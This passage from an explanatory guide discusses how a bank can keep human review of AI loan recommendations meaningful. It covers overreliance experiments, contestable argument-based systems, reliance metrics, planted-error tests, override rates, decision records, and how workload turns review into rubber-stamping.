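Showing people evidence on all three prices made them much less likely to agree with wrong predictions and took no longer. But they also disagreed with more right predictions, and for most banks right predictions would be more common than wrong ones. Even if everyone who avoided a wrong prediction chose the right price, leaving out the recommendation would cause more mistakes than it prevented once the model was right more than about 76% of the time. This assumes that people would agree with right and wrong predictions at the same rates if the model were better.

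People also followed misleading evidence. In a smaller experiment where participants explained their choices, the evidence for one expensive house pointed to a medium price. Everyone who saw evidence for all three prices chose medium.

A later experiment found no benefit. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 participants in Germany to estimate how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income. He scored each estimate by its squared distance from the truth, so lower scores are better and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

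| Help | Average score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request, no recommendation | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but the extra time was. When evidence was available on request, the closest match to Miller's proposal, participants took about 10 seconds longer than with a recommendation, an increase of a quarter. Only 63% of the group that could request evidence opened it in every round, even though accurate estimates could earn them up to £6.

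The two experiments differ in several ways that might explain the results. Le and colleagues showed people the evidence automatically, while Kornowicz made them click to see it. His model was also only slightly more accurate than unaided people, so they had little to learn from it. Neither experiment involved experts, the people Miller had in mind.

An assistant can also help people organise information they have found themselves. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026) presents one that summarises a person's notes and then asks about their priorities or what they still need to know. In two experiments with 54 people each, participants chose between two options after uncovering information piece by piece. They were more accurate and more confident with the assistant, especially when it was hard to predict whether further searching would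 help. Detailed summaries led people to explore more than short ones did. This would suit an officer's notes from a long file, but a neutral summary of those notes can't add a fact the officer overlooked.

For routine loans, the bank has good reason to keep the recommendation and ask for evidence on both sides after the officer has formed a first view. It could omit the recommendation for large or unusual applications, where the officer has more time and the score may be less reliable.

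### Arguments that a reviewer can attack

A list of evidence for and against a loan doesn't show how the points add up, or what would happen if one of them were wrong. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) use a language model to produce arguments, give each a starting strength, and link it to the arguments it supports or attacks. A fixed formula then calculates the conclusion. A person who disagrees can change a strength or add an argument, and the formula recalculates the result.

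Suppose the conclusion "approve the loan" starts at 0.5, and the system recommends approval if it ends above 0.5. High debts attack it with strength 0.7 and late payments with strength 0.3. One standard formula combines the attacks as

1 − (1 − 0.7)(1 − 0.3) = 0.79

With no supporting argument, the conclusion falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.79, or about 0.11, and the system recommends refusal. The officer then adds the relative's guarantee as a supporting argument with strength 0.9. Support now exceeds attack by 0.11, so the conclusion rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.11, or about 0.56, and the system recommends approval.

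The arguments faithfully explain the result, since the formula calculates the result from them, but they don't explain where their strengths came from. If the officer had given the guarantee a strength of 0.7, the conclusion would have ended at about 0.46 and the system would still have recommended refusal. Nobody can look up whether 0.7 or 0.9 is correct, so an officer could keep adjusting the number until the system gave the answer they wanted. The bank should therefore set strengths for common arguments in advance and require a reason for any change.

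*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) describes ArgEval, a system that builds general arguments for each possible decision from written policy documents, then applies them to individual cases. Correcting a general argument can therefore affect later cases too. This would save officers from correcting the same mistake repeatedly, but one officer's error could also affect every later applicant, so someone else should approve such changes.

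*ArgLLM-App* (2026) presents an interactive version of Freedman and colleagues' method. Before using such a system, a bank should test whether officers who can attack the arguments catch more wrong recommendations. The bank could not infer this from accuracy on claim verification, the task Freedman and colleagues studied, because a system can be accurate by itself while its users attack the wrong arguments.

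### Measuring whether review works

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Overall accuracy measures this badly. Suppose three officers each review 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right:

| | Officer A | Officer B | Officer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 72 of 80 | 76 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
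| Wrong recommendations accepted | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Overreliance | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Underreliance | 10% | 5% | 0% |

Officer C accepts everything, perhaps without reading it, and decides as many cases correctly as each of the other two. B wrongly rejects four fewer recommendations than A but wrongly accepts four more. A is therefore the better reviewer if accepting a wrong recommendation does more harm than rejecting a right one, and B is better if it does less.

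The bank can also measure an officer's ability to spot wrong recommendations separately from their general willingness to reject recommendations. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses two such measures to compare people who received recommendations with people who explored evidence without them. For loan reviews, let H be the share of wrong recommendations that an officer rejects and F the share of right recommendations that the officer rejects. Z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. Sensitivity is Z(H) − Z(F), and the decision criterion is −0.5[Z(H) + Z(F)].

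A rejects 40% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones, which gives a sensitivity of 1.03 and a criterion of 0.77. B has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a criterion of 1.24, so B is somewhat worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones and more reluctant to reject any. Training in how to read a credit file might improve B's sensitivity, and making recommendations less work to reject might reduce the reluctance.

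The officers' first views show whether a recommendation led them into an error or matched one they had already made. Experiments such as *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) collect a judgement before and after the advice and compare the two. Suppose that A's first view was right in five of the 12 cases where A accepted a wrong recommendation. In those five cases, A abandoned a correct decision because of the recommendation. In the other seven, A had already made the same mistake and the review failed to correct it.

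All these measures require someone to know which recommendations were right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that this is especially difficult when a language model gives free-form advice, which may be partly correct or a matter of opinion. The bank can score the claims in such advice separately instead of scoring the whole answer.

### Planted errors and override rates

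A bank can create cases with known answers by planting errors. Staff take closed files, change one fact in some of them, and mix all the files in with the officer's normal work. They might remove the rent from one file and put a repaid loan back into another. They should also include unaltered files with correct recommendations, because otherwise an officer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

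Each error has to be consistent throughout the file and memo. If the credit file lists the repaid loan but the memo leaves it out, the test measures whether officers notice contradictions, not whether they check facts. The bank should also try each type of error in several files. Ghosh and colleagues used a different error in each flawed task, so, as they acknowledge, they can't compare how hard the types were to detect.

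Small tests give very uncertain results. If one officer accepts 12 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%, so the test can't distinguish A from B. Pooling results from ten officers would give the bank a reasonable estimate for the team, but not a fair ranking of individuals.

Officers may also become more suspicious than usual if a large share of the files contains errors. The bank should keep planted errors rare, tell officers that tests take place but not when, and make sure no test decision reaches a real applicant. Even a good test covers only the errors its designers thought of. If they didn't include errors involving guarantors, for example, the test won't show whether officers notice such errors.

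The override rate, the share of recommendations that officers reject or change, is much easier to collect, but it doesn't show whether they overrode the right ones. Officer A's rate is 16%, B's is 8% and C's is 0%. A rate of 0% would be ideal if the system were always right. If 20 of 100 recommendations are wrong, an officer with a 20% rate could have rejected exactly those 20 and decided all 100 cases correctly, or rejected 20 at random and decided about 68 correctly.

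The override rate is more useful as a warning. If officers receive similar files and one officer never overrides a recommendation, or if everyone's rate drops late in the afternoon, a manager should find out why. Logs of which documents officers open can help, since *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work linking overreliance to how thoroughly people read and verify AI output. A manager shouldn't set a target for overrides, because officers could meet it by rejecting sound recommendations.

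### What to keep so that someone can re-examine the decision

TechTarget, a technology news site, distinguishes an audit trail, which records that a user approved something at a certain time, from a decision trail, which records how the decision came about. For the applicant with the flat, the bank should keep:

| What to keep | In this case |
|---|---|
| Evidence available at the start | Dated copies of the payslips, the credit file and the form with the blank box |
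| System version and output | The scoring rule in force, the score of −1.5 and the recommended refusal |
| What the officer saw | The memo as displayed, including its flagged assumptions |
| The officer's first view | "Refuse, fairly sure", saved before the recommendation appeared |
| Checks and new evidence | The phone call, the bank statements and the tenancy agreement |
| Every rerun | £52,000 gave 0.08; £51,000 gave −0.04 |
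| Policy applied | Documented rent counts in full |
| Decision, reason and owner | Approved because of the rent, with the officer's name |

The displayed memo matters because the officer may have seen an incomplete summary. If the memo didn't mention the blank box, a complaint handler would look for the fault in the software as well as the officer's work.

The officer should write down the reason for the decision when making it. A language model could later produce a convincing reason from the same file, but it would not be a record of why the officer decided that way. Writing only "Agreed with the system" isn't enough, because it leaves nothing to check.

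The bank can test its records by giving a few to another officer each month. If that officer can't reproduce both scores and explain why the decision changed, the record is incomplete.

### How review turns into automatic approval

Suppose the full procedure, including the phone call, takes 12 minutes. An officer can then review 35 applications in a seven-hour day. If the bank assigns 100, the officer has about four minutes for each. The officer will probably drop the call first because it takes longest and the applicant may not answer, even though it was the only step that revealed the rent.

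Many review screens make this worse by requiring a written reason for rejecting a recommendation but only a click for accepting it. This gives an officer who is behind schedule a strong incentive to accept. The bank may not notice from its accuracy figures that officers have stopped reviewing, since Officer C gets 80 of 100 decisions right without reviewing anything. Members of MIT Sloan Management Review's expert panel warned that people overseeing unexplained systems end up rubber-stamping the systems' decisions. Officers who have too little time can do the same even when the explanation is good.

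Better tools don't necessarily make review faster. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics reported less mental workload with an AI system. But the senior clinicians spent extra time checking and criticising its output, which is what a hospital should want from them. A bank that introduces explanations and then raises the daily quota may leave officers too little time to use them.

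If the bank can't hire more officers, it can decide openly where to spend their time. Of the 100 applications, an officer could spend the full 12 minutes on each of 20, made up of 15 in which a flagged assumption could reverse the result and five chosen at random. This takes four hours and leaves a little over two minutes for each of the other 80. The random five matter because the software won't flag a guarantee that its rule ignores.

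Two minutes is enough to read the memo's table and look for a fact that the score leaves out, but not to verify anything. The record for those 80 applications should show that they had only a brief check. If officers accept nearly all of the recommendations, the bank should treat those decisions as automated in practice, which may affect its legal duties to applicants.
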